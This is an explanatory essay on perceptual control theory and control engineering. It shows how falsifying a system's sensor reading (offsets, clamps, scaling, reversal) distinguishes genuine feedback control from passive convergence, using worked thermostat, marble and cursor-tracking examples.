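# Falsifying a system's sensor to tell control from passive convergence

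## Why pushing a system does not show how it settles

A system can keep a quantity near one value by measuring it and correcting deviations, or physical forces can carry the quantity there without any measurement. The two cases can look alike from outside. Sensor falsification distinguishes them by giving the system a false measurement and checking whether the quantity settles at a different value.

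A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and stops at the bottom. If someone flicks it, it returns there. A thermostat set to 20 °C in winter brings a cold room up to 20 °C and lets an overheated one cool to the same temperature. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the room returns to 20 °C afterwards. The *physical variable* is the quantity in the world whose settling needs explaining, here the marble's position or the room's temperature. Its *resting value* is the value at which it settles, whatever the cause.

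The marble and the room share two properties that Mark Bedau, following Ernest Nagel, calls plasticity and persistence in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it makes up for whatever threatens to keep the system from that end. Bedau points out that the marble in the bowl behaves in both ways, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. He compares it with the regulation of water in mammalian blood, which the kidneys and muscles hold at about 90 per cent, and which he counts as goal-directed. Someone who had only a record of each quantity recovering from disturbances would find plasticity and persistence in both.

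### The loop and the slope

The thermostat's sensor turns the temperature of the air around it into a signal, called the *reading*. Perceptual control theory, an account of human and animal behaviour that William Powers and others developed from the 1950s on, calls this signal the perception. The *comparator* computes the difference between the reading and the *reference value*, the reading at which the thermostat stops correcting, here 20 °C. If the reading is 18 °C, the difference is two degrees and the heater comes on. The heater warms the air around the sensor, so the reading rises, the difference shrinks, and the heater cuts back. (A cheap thermostat only switches its heater on and off, so the room's temperature wobbles around 20 °C, but this does not affect the argument.) A *controller* is a system that acts on the physical variable in response to its reading, and so opposes departures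 from some value.

In this loop, the reference value applies to the reading, and to the room only through the reading. The reading itself does not show what the reference value is. In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, Powers (1993) gives the example of a boiler attendant whose supervisor tells him to keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch. The gauge shows only the actual pressure, so the attendant has to remember the 300 and compare it with the gauge.

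The other feature is that a thermostat can counteract outside influences without sensing them separately. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) mentions the weather and the number of people in the room as things that would change a room's temperature if the thermostat did not act. An outside influence that acts on the physical variable itself is called a *disturbance*. The thermostat has no sensor for weather or people. It measures only the air temperature that they and the heater together produce, which is enough to counteract the disturbances if the loop is strong. The loop's strength is measured by its *loop gain*, which is how strongly the loop opposes a deviation in one pass around it.

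The marble returns because gravity pulls it straight down while the bowl pushes on it at right angles to the surface, leaving a net force along the slope towards the bottom. The size of this force depends on how steep the wall is, and near the bottom of a round bowl it is roughly proportional to the marble's distance from the centre. At the lowest point the surface is level and the force is zero. Friction gradually slows the marble to a stop.

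So the restoring force depends directly on the marble's position. Nothing in the bowl measures that position, transmits it, or stores a value to compare it with. The bottom of the bowl is a *passive attractor*, a state to which a system returns through forces that depend on the physical variable itself rather than on a measurement of it.

### What pushing leaves undecided

Both systems oppose a push, and the opposition grows with the displacement and points back towards the resting value. In *A brief introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, the basic part of Powers's definition of control is that A controls B if A acts in a way that strongly counteracts the effect of anything that disturbs B. Read loosely, this would mean that the bowl controls the marble, because its wall counteracts every push on the marble, though Powers says that this is not the whole definition.

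Measuring the recovery more finely does not separate controllers from passive systems, because either can recover well or badly. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes experiments in which people moved a stick to steady a bar of light on a screen while a computer disturbed it. Powers put their loop gain typically at 30 or more, and a gain of 30 leaves about 3 per cent of a disturbance's effect uncorrected. A steep enough bowl holds a marble just as tightly, while a thermostat with a weak heater in a draughty house does much worse than either.

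A steady push does not distinguish control from passive convergence either. Under a constant sideways force, the marble comes to rest a little way up the wall, where the pull back down the slope equals the force. Many controlled systems also shift under a constant push, because their controllers do not cancel it completely. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, analyses the Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines with two spinning weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve. On Weinberger's analysis, the speed at which the engine settles falls somewhat as the workload rises, although textbooks commonly describe the governor as holding the speed constant.

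Weinberger's conclusion also rules out using the presence of negative feedback to tell control from passive convergence. His simplest case is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If you pour in a bucket of water, the greater depth raises the pressure at the drain, so water runs out faster and the depth falls until outflow again equals inflow. The depth thus influences its own rate of change in the opposing direction, which is all that negative feedback in the general sense requires. A pendulum also has negative feedback. The presence of a feedback loop is therefore little evidence that the loop passes through a sensor reading.

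Powers knew that resistance to pushes is only half of the evidence. His mailing-list message *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (Powers, 1995) describes perceptual control theory's Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter predicts how far a known influence should move a variable, applies the influence, and checks whether the actual effect is at least ten times smaller. If it is, something must be opposing the influence, and the experimenter traces the opposition to the organism.

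The weakness of this first half is that the prediction depends on which forces the experimenter has already counted. Someone who knows the shape of the bowl correctly predicts the marble's small displacement and has nothing left to explain, while someone who thinks the marble is on a flat table expects it to roll away and has to explain why it doesn't. Nobody starts with a complete list of the forces at work in an animal, because its workings are mostly hidden. Powers therefore also requires the experimenter to show that the organism has to sense the variable in order to oppose the push. If vision seems to be the relevant sense, the experimenter can blindfold the person and push again. If the systematic opposition stops, the person was controlling the variable. If it continues, the experimenter has picked the wrong variable and has to look for another.

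### Falsifying the reading

Sensor falsification, or spoofing, gives the system a false reading instead of blocking its sensor. The experimenter changes the reading without directly disturbing the physical variable, then checks whether the variable's resting value moves. A controller that acts on that reading will move the variable away from its old resting value until the false reading matches the reference value. A passive attractor will stay where it was, because none of its forces depends on a reading.

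Suppose the room is at 20 °C on a cold day, and a small lamp beside the sensor keeps the sensor three degrees warmer than the room. The reading jumps to 23 °C. The heater cuts back, the room loses heat through its walls, and the reading falls with the room's temperature. When the room reaches 17 °C, the reading is 20 °C, the difference is zero, and the heater resumes at whatever rate keeps the room at 17 °C. The room's new resting value is three degrees below the old one, though the lamp did nothing to cool the room. An ice pack on the sensor would have the opposite effect.

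An *offset* falsifies the reading by adding a constant to it, as the lamp does. A *clamp* holds the reading at a fixed value whatever the room's temperature. A thermostat with its reading clamped at 25 °C never turns the heater on, and the room drifts down towards the temperature outdoors.

In a sense, the controller does resist the lamp, just as it resists an open window. Powers, in his 1993 paper, observes that, from inside the system, an added contribution to a sensor's state is the same as an influence on the controlled quantity. The thermostat therefore responds to three false degrees as it would to three real ones, by reducing the heat. This returns the room to 20 °C if the three degrees are real, but if they come from the lamp, it cools a room that was already at the right temperature. Similarly, if the boiler attendant's gauge reads 20 pounds too high, he will hold the pressure at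 280 pounds for as long as he has only the gauge to go by.

An unheated room with an ordinary thermometer on the wall also drifts back to a resting temperature, close to the one outdoors, after any warming or cooling. If the same lamp raises the thermometer's reading by three degrees, the room's temperature does not change. Similarly, if a camera shows the marble's position on a screen and the image is shifted a few centimetres to the left, the marble does not move. Falsifying a reading can change the physical variable only if the reading feeds back to that variable.

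The occupant of an office in UC Davis's Math Sciences Building found it chronically cold despite being able to adjust the thermostat. Facilities staff visited and found the thermostat directly behind a computer monitor, whose warm air raised the reading above the room's temperature. Builders of control systems take care to prevent accidental offsets like this. Powers wrote in 1978 that a control system is useful only if its input depends strictly on the effect the user cares about and is protected from all other influences, and the test deliberately removes that protection.

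Even a change in where a system settles is not enough to show that the system uses a reading. If you wedge a book under one side of the bowl, the marble rolls to a new spot and stops, and it returns there if you flick it. This happens without any signal about the marble's position, because tilting the bowl changes the slope of the wall at every point and so moves the point where the restoring force is zero. The bathtub behaves the same way. In Weinberger's model, widening the drain makes the water settle at a lower depth, although no part of the tub measures depth. The test is therefore informative only if the intervention acts on a reading and leaves the restoring force unchanged.

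We can check this with the thermostat by disconnecting the heater and putting the lamp beside the sensor again. The room's temperature now changes as it would have without the lamp, which shows that the lamp had affected the room through the sensor's reading and the heater. A lamp powerful enough to warm the room would fail the check, because it would disturb the room's temperature as well as falsify the reading. There is no such link to disconnect between the book and the marble.

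### Where the idea comes from

Most of this reasoning goes back to perceptual control theory and to Powers's claim that control systems control what they sense, so changing how a system senses will change what happens in the world. Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define goal-directed systems in a way that excluded pendulums and marbles. Bedau reviews several of these attempts and finds them all inadequate.

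Experiments on trained artificial agents provide another analogue. An experimenter can show an agent a false view of a maze without changing the maze, which is an *observation edit*, or rebuild the maze and let the agent observe it correctly, which is an *environment edit*. Rebuilding changes both the maze and what the agent observes, so if the agent then ends up somewhere else, either change could be responsible.

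## What a false reading does to a controller and to a passive system

How far a false reading moves a controlled variable depends on how strongly the controller acts, and a simple model of a heated room is enough to work this out. Let x be the room's temperature and dx/dt the rate at which it changes, in degrees per hour:

dx/dt = −a(x − x_e) + k(r − (x + b)) + d

The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls. This leak cools the room by a degrees per hour for every degree that the room is warmer than the outdoor temperature, x_e. The second term is the heater. The thermostat's reading is x + b, where the offset b is zero for an accurate sensor. The heater warms the room by k degrees per hour for every degree that the reading is below the reference value r. Engineers call this *proportional control*, because the heater's output is proportional to the difference that the comparator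 computes. The last term, d, is a disturbance that acts on the room itself, such as sunshine through a window.

The room settles when the three terms add up to zero. Setting dx/dt to zero and collecting the terms that contain x gives (a + k)x = a·x_e + k(r − b) + d, so the resting value is

x* = (a·x_e + k(r − b) + d) / (a + k)

Without a disturbance, this is a weighted average of the outdoor temperature, with weight a, and r − b, with weight k. The offset b appears only in r − b, so raising the reading by two degrees has the same effect on the room as turning the thermostat down by two degrees.

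Suppose a is 1 per hour, k is 9 per hour, the outdoor temperature is 10 °C, and the dial is set to 20 °C. With an accurate sensor and no disturbance, the room settles at (10 + 180)/10 = 19 °C. It stays one degree below the reference value because a proportional heater gives out heat only while the sensor reads below that value. At 19 °C, the room loses 9 degrees per hour through the leak, and the one-degree difference makes the heater add the same amount.

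### The room's passive twin

With these numbers and an accurate sensor, the room's equation simplifies to

dx/dt = −10(x − 19) + d

The same equation describes an unheated shed with very thin walls when the outdoor air is 19 °C. The shed gains or loses 10 degrees per hour for every degree of difference from the outdoor air. It has no thermostat, so it is a passive twin of the heated room.

Because the two equations are identical, the room and the shed respond the same way to any disturbance, steady or varying. A disturbance of 2 °C per hour moves both from 19 °C to 19.2 °C. If someone briefly warms either by a degree, the extra warmth shrinks to a little over a third of a degree in six minutes.

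Suppose we add a thermometer to the shed, then place a small lamp beside it and another beside the room's thermostat, so that each sensor reads two degrees too high. The shed stays at 19 °C because its equation does not contain b. The heated room moves to (10 + 9 × 18)/10 = 17.2 °C.

As in the earlier lamp example, the heater cuts out at first and the room cools. (In the equation, the heater actively cools the room whenever the reading is above 20 °C, as a reversible heat pump would. A heater that can only heat brings the room to the same resting temperature about two minutes later.) The room settles at 17.2 °C, where the reading is 19.2 °C and the heater supplies 7.2 degrees per hour, matching what the room now loses through the leak. The room has cooled by 1.8 degrees, but the reading is only 0.2 degrees above where it began.

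The thermostat also settles at a reading of 19.2 °C when its sensor is accurate and a disturbance warms the room by 2 °C per hour. The room is then at 19.2 °C, whereas with the falsified sensor it is at 17.2 °C. This is a numerical example of Powers's remark about contributions added at the sensor. Telling the two cases apart requires an independent measurement of the room's temperature.

### Why resisting pushes means following the sensor

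Powers and colleagues calculate the loop gain by multiplying the constants that convert one signal into the next around the loop. For the room, L = k/a = 9. If the room warms by 1 degree, the reading rises by 1 degree and the heating falls by 9 degrees per hour. Because the leak changes by 1 degree per hour for each degree of room temperature, that cut alone would eventually lower the room's temperature by 9 degrees.

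Without the controller, a steady disturbance d would move the room by d/a, so 2 °C per hour would warm it by two degrees. With the controller, the shift is d/(a + k), or 0.2 degrees. The controller therefore cuts the effect of a disturbance to a fraction

a/(a + k) = 1/(1 + L)

of its uncontrolled size, here a tenth. An offset b moves the room by −kb/(a + k), so the fraction of the sensor's error that the controller passes on to the room, in the opposite direction, is

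k/(a + k) = L/(1 + L)

which is nine tenths here. Control engineers call 1/(1 + L) the *sensitivity* and L/(1 + L) the *complementary sensitivity*. They add up to 1 for any loop gain. If an engineer strengthens the heater's response so that the room resists pushes better, the room also follows a false sensor more fully.

A control loop that removes nine tenths of a real two-degree warming must also remove nine tenths of a false one, because it responds to both through the same sensor reading.

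Engineers know this result as a drawback of feedback. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) lists measurement noise entering the system as one of feedback's bad properties, along with the risk of instability. Its equations also distinguish the true variable from the measured one. A sensor error is multiplied by −L/(1 + L) in the true variable but by only 1/(1 + L) in the measurement, which is why the room's reading hardly moved while the room went cold. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) derives the same trade-off and treats it as fundamental to design, since any change in loop gain that lowers one sensitivity raises the other.

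Designers avoid the trade-off partly by treating slow and fast signals differently. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that the two sensitivities cannot both be small at the same frequency, but rarely need to be. Disturbances mostly change slowly and measurement noise mostly changes fast, so a designer makes the loop gain large for slow signals and small for fast ones. A constant offset does not change at all, so the high gain intended for disturbances acts fully on it too.

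The heated room behaves like this without any special design, because it takes time to warm and cool. A false reading that changes quickly can therefore leave a strongly controlled variable almost unchanged. If the sensor's error swings smoothly between +2 and −2 degrees once a minute, the room's temperature swings by only about 0.05 degrees either way. If the error swings once every six minutes, the temperature swings by about 0.28 degrees either way.

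Lanari points out in *Performance* that for such swinging signals, the magnitudes of the two sensitivities need not add up to 1, although the full quantities, which include the timing of each swing, do. When the signal swings once every six minutes, the room passes on about 14 per cent of a sensor error and lets through about 99 per cent of a disturbance's uncontrolled effect. The exact trade-off between percentages holds for steady disturbances and steady sensor offsets, once the system has settled.

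### Measuring how much of the restoring force uses the reading

A push measures a system's total restoring strength, a + k, and a sensor offset measures the share of it that depends on the reading, so together they give both constants. In the heated room, a push of 2 °C per hour shifts the temperature by 0.2 °C, so a + k is 2/0.2 = 10 per hour. Offsetting the sensor by 2 °C shifts the temperature by 1.8 °C, so nine tenths of the restoring strength depends on the reading, which makes k equal to 9 and a equal to 1. In the shed, the same two experiments give a total of 10 and a share of zero.

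Some rooms fall between these two cases. Suppose a and k are both 5 per hour, with 18 °C outdoors and the dial at 20 °C. This room also rests at 19 °C, returns as fast as the other two, and moves to 19.2 °C under the same push. With an offset of two degrees, it settles at 18 °C, halfway between where a perfect controller would settle and where the shed does. So the size of the shift shows how much a system's stability depends on the reading.

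If the lamp also warmed the room, its heat would belong in d, and the experimenter would have to subtract its effect before calculating anything from the shift.

### Controllers that remove the whole error

A thermostat that holds a room at exactly 20 °C in cold weather cannot be purely proportional, because a proportional heater would have nothing to respond to at 20 °C. One way to build it is *integral control*, in which the difference sets how fast the heater's output changes instead of setting the output itself. If u is the heater's output and m is a positive constant, then

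du/dt = m(r − (x + b))

While the reading is below the reference value, the output keeps rising, and while the reading is above, it keeps falling. The output can stay constant only when the reading equals the reference value exactly. If the room settles at all, it must therefore settle at

x* = r − b

Under integral control, the room's resting temperature does not depend on the outdoor temperature or on a steady disturbance. With the dial at 20 °C, the room rests at 20 °C, and a steady disturbance displaces it only until the heater's output adjusts. A sensor that reads 2 °C too high moves the room to 18 °C. For steady signals, integral control behaves like proportional control with unlimited loop gain, so it cancels a disturbance completely but shifts the room temperature by the full amount of a sensor error.

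*Experimenting with the control paradigm* (Powers, 1992) gives programmers a few lines of code that demonstrate this. The program repeatedly computes the perception from a physical quantity, subtracts it from a reference signal of 20, and adds a fraction of the difference to the output. Both the perception and the physical quantity rise to 20. Halfway through the run, a disturbance adds 10 to the physical quantity. Within five steps the output falls from 20 to 10, which cancels the disturbance and returns the perception to 20.

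Powers then has the reader halve the sensor's sensitivity. The perception again rises to 20 rather than settling at 10, but it rises more slowly, and the physical quantity goes to nearly 40. The output also doubles, because it takes twice as much of the physical quantity to produce the same perception. He concludes that a control system can be said to control the physical quantity only as long as its way of sensing that quantity stays the same.

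### Scaling, clamping and reversing the reading

Halving the sensitivity is a *scaling error*, which multiplies the reading by a constant s instead of adding to it. Under integral control, the variable settles at r/s, which is 20/0.5 = 40 in Powers's program. In the proportional room, replacing x + b with s·x gives a resting value of (a·x_e + k·r + d)/(a + k·s). With s = 0.5, the heated room would rest at 190/5.5, or about 34.5 °C, if the heater were strong enough. Unlike an offset, scaling also changes the loop gain. Each real degree changes the reading by only half a degree, so the loop gain falls from 9 to 4.5. The push of 2 °C per hour then moves the room by 0.36 degrees instead of 0.2.

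Clamping the thermostat's reading at 19 °C, whatever the room's actual temperature, removes the feedback. The heater then supplies a constant 9 degrees per hour, exactly what the room needs to stay at 19 °C, so the resting value does not change. An experimenter who checked only the resting value would wrongly classify the room as passive, like the shed. But the same push that moved the room to 19.2 °C before the clamp now moves it to 21 °C, because the heater no longer turns down as the room warms. The shed still stops at 19.2 °C. The clamped room also recovers from a brief warming ten times more slowly, because only the leak brings it back to 19 °C.

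In 1978, Powers classed systems by their loop gain. A clamped controller belongs in his class of zero loop gain, where causes run in a straight line from input to output, because the clamp deliberately stops the controller's behaviour from affecting what it senses. Powers argued that to place an organism in this class, one would have to show that its behaviour has no effect on what it senses, which he thought impossible under any normal circumstance.

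If the clamp holds the reading at some other value, the room can move much further than it would with an offset. No change in the room can bring the clamped reading closer to the reference value, so the heater never eases off. Clamping the reading at 18 °C instead of 19 °C makes the heater supply 18 degrees per hour, and the room climbs to 28 °C if the heater is powerful enough. Each degree of change in the clamped value moves the room by L degrees, here nine. The effect is more extreme with an integral controller, whose output keeps rising until the heater is at full power if the reading is clamped even slightly below the reference value.

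Reversing the sign of the reading has a more violent effect. Suppose that a fault mirrors the reading around 19 °C, so that the thermostat registers a room at 19.5 °C as one at 18.5 °C. The room's equation becomes

dx/dt = 8(x − 19) + d

The room can still balance at 19 °C, but any small warming now increases the heating, and the deviation doubles about every five minutes. The room ends up as hot as the heater can make it or, if it cooled first, at the outdoor temperature with the heater off. The shed still returns to 19 °C despite its mirrored thermometer.

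Powers calls this arrangement positive loop gain and shows that a system can settle under it only if the gain is below 1. Even then, the system amplifies disturbances. At a gain of 0.9, its own action adds nine times the effect of the disturbance alone. Since a controller that resists pushes well has a loop gain far above 1, reversing its reading should make it run away rather than settle.

The table below gives the predicted resting temperatures, in °C, for both kinds of heated room. The dial is set to 20 °C, it is 10 °C outdoors, the heater has enough power, and the push is 2 °C per hour. In every row, the passive shed rests at 19 °C, or at 19.2 °C with the push.

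| What happens to the reading | Proportional room | Same room, pushed | Integral room | Same room, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 19 | 19.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Offset of +2 °C | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18 | 18 |
| Halved | 34.5 | 34.9 | 40 | 40 |
| Clamped at its usual resting value | 19 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| Mirrored around its usual resting value | 19, unstable | runs away | 20, unstable | runs away |

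Which of these falsifications an experimenter should use depends on practical matters, such as how much of an excursion the system can survive.

### Weak controllers

Low loop gain makes the shift smaller. If the heater's response k were only 0.5 per hour against a leak of 1, the loop gain would be 0.5, and a two-degree offset would move the room about 0.67 degrees, a third of the offset. With the same controller, any steady push would still have two thirds of the effect it would have without control.

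Participants on the perceptual control theory mailing list discussed how often such weak controllers occur in living things. Jeff Hunter summarized Powers's rule of thumb as a loop gain of at least 5, and preferably 10 to 100, for a proper control system. (Powers and Hunter write these gains as negative numbers because the feedback opposes the deviation.) Hunter suspected that the rule reflected the machines Powers had designed and was too strict for most control systems in organisms. Hunter's simulated controller had a gain of at most 0.5, yet it kept its environment within 8 units of zero 93 per cent of the time.

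Powers (1992), in *Loose control systems*, replied that the rule came from measurements. Most of the control systems he and his colleagues had investigated had gains well over 30. Some had measured 200, and in visual control tasks the gain ran into the thousands, apparently because the output was integrating. He granted that a gain of 0.5 might occasionally be enough, but saw little point in a controller that left two thirds of every disturbance uncorrected.

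Powers's measurements support high gains in the behaviour he studied, but they do not show that every regulated variable in an organism has a high gain. Hunter's example is still a controller by the definition used here. Even a controller that just meets the rule's minimum gain of 5 would respond strongly to a falsified sensor. It passes on five sixths of the offset, so a two-degree offset would move the room by about 1.67 degrees.

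Above that minimum, the exact gain hardly affects how far the room moves. With a loop gain of 10 the room would move by 1.82 degrees, and with a loop gain of 100 by 1.98. Powers and colleagues make the same point about the reference signal, whose effect on the perception becomes less sensitive to changes in gain as the gain grows. This is useful because a high gain is hard to measure from outside. Powers (1993), in *S-R & PCT*, imagines a controller with a gain of a million. An observer would see its output cancel each disturbance while the controlled variable stayed put, much as with any other strong controller, and would not see the output vary a million times as much as the variable. The observer could still predict that an offset would move the variable by almost exactly the size of the offset.

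If a system strongly resists pushes but moves by only a small part of the offset, most of its resistance does not depend on the falsified reading. That part may come from passive forces, as in the shed, or from other sensors the experimenter left alone.

If no shift appears, the experimenter can still put an upper limit on the loop gain, L. Suppose an offset of two degrees produces no visible change, and the experimenter could have detected a shift of 0.1 degrees. Any controller acting on that reading must then pass on less than 5 per cent of the offset, so L/(1 + L) is below 0.05 and L is below about 0.053. A loop that weak would remove less than 5 per cent of the effect of a steady push.

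## Planning and running the test

The calculations for the heated room assumed that the experimenter knows which variable the system controls and which signal carries the reading. With an animal or an unfamiliar machine, the experimenter has to find out both before falsifying anything.

### Finding the candidate variable

In *The Nature of Robots*, Powers (1979) sets out the Test for the Controlled Variable in nine steps and illustrates them with a life-sized statue. The experimenter predicts how far various pushes would tilt the statue if nothing controlled its tilt, then pushes it. If it tilts about as far as predicted, the experimenter has not found a control system and the test ends.

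If the statue tilts much less than predicted, something must be pushing back. It may only be an iron rod behind the statue, which the experimenter left out of the prediction. But suppose that whenever someone pushes the statue east, the base tilts west by just enough to cancel the push. Motors under the base are wired to a black box a few yards away.

The experimenter still has to find the box's sensor and block it. In Powers's story, the experimenter first suspects a photocell on a stand near the statue. Covering it turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists pushes, so the photocell serves another purpose. The experimenter then disconnects four strain gauges in the base that are wired to the black box, and a push tilts the statue. If the experimenter finds no such sensor, Powers tells them to stop, because nothing has proven that a control system exists.

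Later descriptions of the test sometimes rely on disturbances alone. In *You Say You Had a Revolution*, the psychologist Richard Marken (2009) has the experimenter keep disturbing the variable until convinced that everything that should affect it has little or no effect. The experimenter may then tentatively conclude that the system controls the variable. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* likewise treats a person's removal of a disturbance's effect as evidence of control. Without Powers's sensor steps, though, such evidence does not rule out passive convergence, such as that of a marble in a bowl.

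Marken's example is a beaver that may be controlling the loudness of running water. The experimenter plays the sound through a loudspeaker, and the beaver might respond by piling material around the speaker until the noise stops. The loudspeaker counts as a push if the candidate variable is the loudness of the water, because it disturbs that loudness directly. It counts as a false reading if the candidate is the amount of water leaking through the dam, because it changes what the beaver hears without changing the leak.

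In *Do it yourself*, Runkel (2003) describes a version of the test that two people can run at a table. They knot two identical rubber bands together, and each person hooks a finger through one end. The controller tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table while the experimenter slowly moves the other end. If a peg holds the controller's end instead, the knot moves half as far as the experimenter's finger. When a person holds that end, the knot hardly moves. Runkel calls this a strong clue to control but not proof, because the knot may stay still for a simpler reason.

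### One cursor out of three

Powers also tried the test on people, using a computer screen with three cursors, one above the other, that drift left and right. A single handle moves all three. If H is the handle's position and D1, D2 and D3 are slow disturbances, the positions of the cursors are

C1 = D1 + H

C2 = D2 − H

C3 = D3 + H

Disturbance D1 is a sine wave, D2 is a smoothed random signal, and D3 is a triangular wave. The participant picks one cursor and holds it still near the middle of the screen for about a minute, while the computer records the handle's position 250 times. The participant can see the disturbances only through their effects on the cursors.

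If someone holds C2 at exactly zero, H has to equal D2 at every moment. In the run that Powers describes, a practised participant chose the middle cursor, which stayed near the centre while the handle's movements matched the disturbance to within a few per cent of full scale. The other two cursors showed no such pattern, so an observer can tell from the records which cursor the participant was controlling.

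The controlled cursor and the handle typically have a correlation of only about 0.1, while the handle and the unseen disturbance have a correlation of about 0.995 in absolute value. The first correlation is low, even though the disturbance can influence the participant's hand only by moving the cursor, because a good controller cancels almost everything the disturbance does to the cursor. The small cursor movements that remain bear little resemblance to the large, smooth movements of the handle.

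Marken tested whether the cursor's small movements drive the handle in some way that the correlation misses. In a 1980 experiment, which he recounts in his 2009 paper, he used the same disturbance on two trials. The participant's handle movements were nearly identical on both trials. If something in the cursor's movements had caused them, the cursor's movements should also have matched closely, but they did not.

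The pattern appears in simulation as well as in people. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated an integral controller and found a correlation of 0.002 between its output and its perception, and −0.999 between its output and the disturbance. *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states* (2021) reports a related pattern in people balancing inverted pendulums, where success was associated with less variable states and more variable actions.

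Marken's demonstration in *The Test for the Controlled Variable* uses these correlations to work out what a person is doing on purpose. The mouse moves three characters on a screen at once, and a separate disturbance also moves each one. The person steers one character around a stream of doughnuts. The program picks the character whose movements correlate least with its own disturbance, because the person's steering counteracts that disturbance.

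However, low correlations do not show that a system uses a reading. Kennaway contrasts his controller with a ball in a bowl, where the ball's position and the restoring force both change in proportion to a slowly changing applied force, so all three correlate strongly. But the output of the proportional heater from the previous section also correlates perfectly with the room's temperature, because it depends only on that temperature while the dial and sensor stay unchanged.

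A passive circuit can also produce the pattern of correlations seen in Kennaway's controller. One example is a capacitor and a resistor connected in series to a slowly varying voltage D. If P is the voltage across the resistor and O is the capacitor's voltage with its sign reversed, then P = O + D, and O changes at a rate proportional to −P. These are the equations of Kennaway's controller with a reference value of zero. The capacitor charges until it cancels nearly all of the applied voltage, so the voltage across the resistor stays near zero, although nothing in the circuit measures it. An experimenter can use the correlations to identify which variable is well protected, but has to falsify a sensor's reading to find out whether the protection depends on that sensor.

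### Area or perimeter

Two variables that usually change together can both appear to be under control. In a demonstration by Marken (2014), *Control of Size*, a program varies the height of a rectangle while the participant adjusts its width with a mouse, trying to keep its "size" equal to that of a circle. The participant might be controlling the area, w × h, or the perimeter, 2(w + h). For each candidate, the program computes a stability factor,

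S = 1 − V_obs/V_exp

where V_obs is the candidate's observed variance and V_exp is the variance expected without control. S is close to 1 for a well-controlled variable and close to 0 for an uncontrolled one.

Marken warns that the perimeter can score high even when the participant is controlling the area. Suppose the participant holds the area at exactly 100 while the height varies evenly between 8 and 12.5. The width then varies between 8 and 12.5 too, but the perimeter stays between 40 and 41. If the width had stayed at 10, the perimeter would have ranged from 36 to 45. S is 1 for the area and about 0.99 for the perimeter, and slightly unsteady hands could easily hide a difference that small.

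A disturbance that makes area and perimeter vary differently can show which one the person is controlling. If the height varies between 5 and 20, the stability score S for the perimeter drops to about 0.88. The program also plots width against height, which gives a curve for someone controlling area and a straight line for someone controlling perimeter. Marken recommends looking for the definition of the variable that gives the highest stability, rather than accepting the first one with a high score.

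Powers points out that even his simple display offers many other candidate variables. For example, a participant could keep cursor 1 level with cursor 2, but not with cursor 3, because the handle moves cursors 1 and 3 equally. The experimenter can rule out any variable that the system cannot affect.

Runkel suggests a demanding standard for ending the search. In his coin game, one player arranges four coins in a secret pattern and corrects any move that breaks it. The other player keeps moving coins until they are certain they can make three moves that will bring a correction and three that will not. The moves that should bring no correction are useful because, without them, a guess that is too broad would go unnoticed. Even a player who reaches this certainty may be sure of a geometric pattern when the coins are really in order of date.

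### Locating the sensor

To find which cursor the participant is controlling, Powers covers the cursors one at a time with a strip of cardboard. The participant should lose control only when the strip hides the controlled cursor. Runkel similarly uses a card to test whether his controller is watching the knot or the experimenter's hand. If the controller is watching the knot, hiding the hand should make no difference, but hiding the knot and the dot should make control much worse. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* quotes Mansell and Huddy, who ask the experimenter to describe all the perceptual information available to the participant, which gives a list of sensors to check.

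The sensor's reading may also depend on several physical variables. Marken notes in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that this is typical of controlled variables. Romeo's distance from Juliet, for example, depends on where both of them are. In Runkel's game, the controller controls the knot's position relative to the dot, and will move the knot if someone moves the paper with the dot on it.

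Powers remarks that if someone were keeping a cursor moving regularly and a slowly swinging prism stood between them and the screen, the movement on the screen would no longer be regular, because the person controls the image they see and not the cursor itself. But a prism shifts the image of everything on the screen, so if the person is lining the cursor up with a mark there, the distance between the two looks the same. To falsify the person's reading of that distance, the experimenter has to shift the cursor's image without shifting the mark's.

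### Choosing the falsification

Suppose Runkel's controller watches the knot and the dot on a screen connected to a camera, while a cover hides the table. Software can then change the image of the knot without changing the image of the dot.

The simplest option is to *block* the reading by removing the knot from the screen. This requires no knowledge of how the sensor represents the variable, and it shows whether control depends on that sensor. The result can be ambiguous, though, because control can also fail for other reasons, such as the controller giving up or the experimenter accidentally disabling something else. In Powers's story, cutting the power to the motors would also have let the statue tilt.

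An offset lets the experimenter make a more specific prediction. If the software draws the knot an inch to the left of its true position, the controller should move the real knot about an inch to the right, then hold it there against further pulls. Drawing it an inch to the right should have the opposite effect. Both results are unlikely to occur by accident. An offset also leaves the feedback working, so the system is less likely to run to an extreme. It is therefore the best first choice when the experimenter can add one to the reading.

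Some sensors are easier to scale, such as a light sensor that the experimenter can cover with tinted glass. But scaling cannot move the resting value if the reference value is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the software doubles the knot's distance from the dot, a knot on the dot still appears on the dot, so a perfect controller would not move it. Scaling works better when the reference value is far from zero, as in Powers's program, which held its perception at 20.

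A clamp suits an experimenter who can replace a signal but cannot measure and alter it in real time. It is riskier than an offset because it removes the feedback. If the image of the knot is frozen an inch to the left of the dot, the controller may keep pulling to the right until a rubber band breaks. A person will probably notice that the image has stopped responding, but a simple thermostat cannot detect that its signal is frozen.

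Reversing the reading produces the fastest and most obvious effect, because the system's first correction makes the error worse. It is suitable only if the experimenter can stop the system quickly. People can learn to cope with a reversal. The middle cursor in Powers's experiment already moves the opposite way to the handle, yet the participant he describes gained control of it after a few wobbles. With a person, a reversal is therefore informative only in the first few moments.

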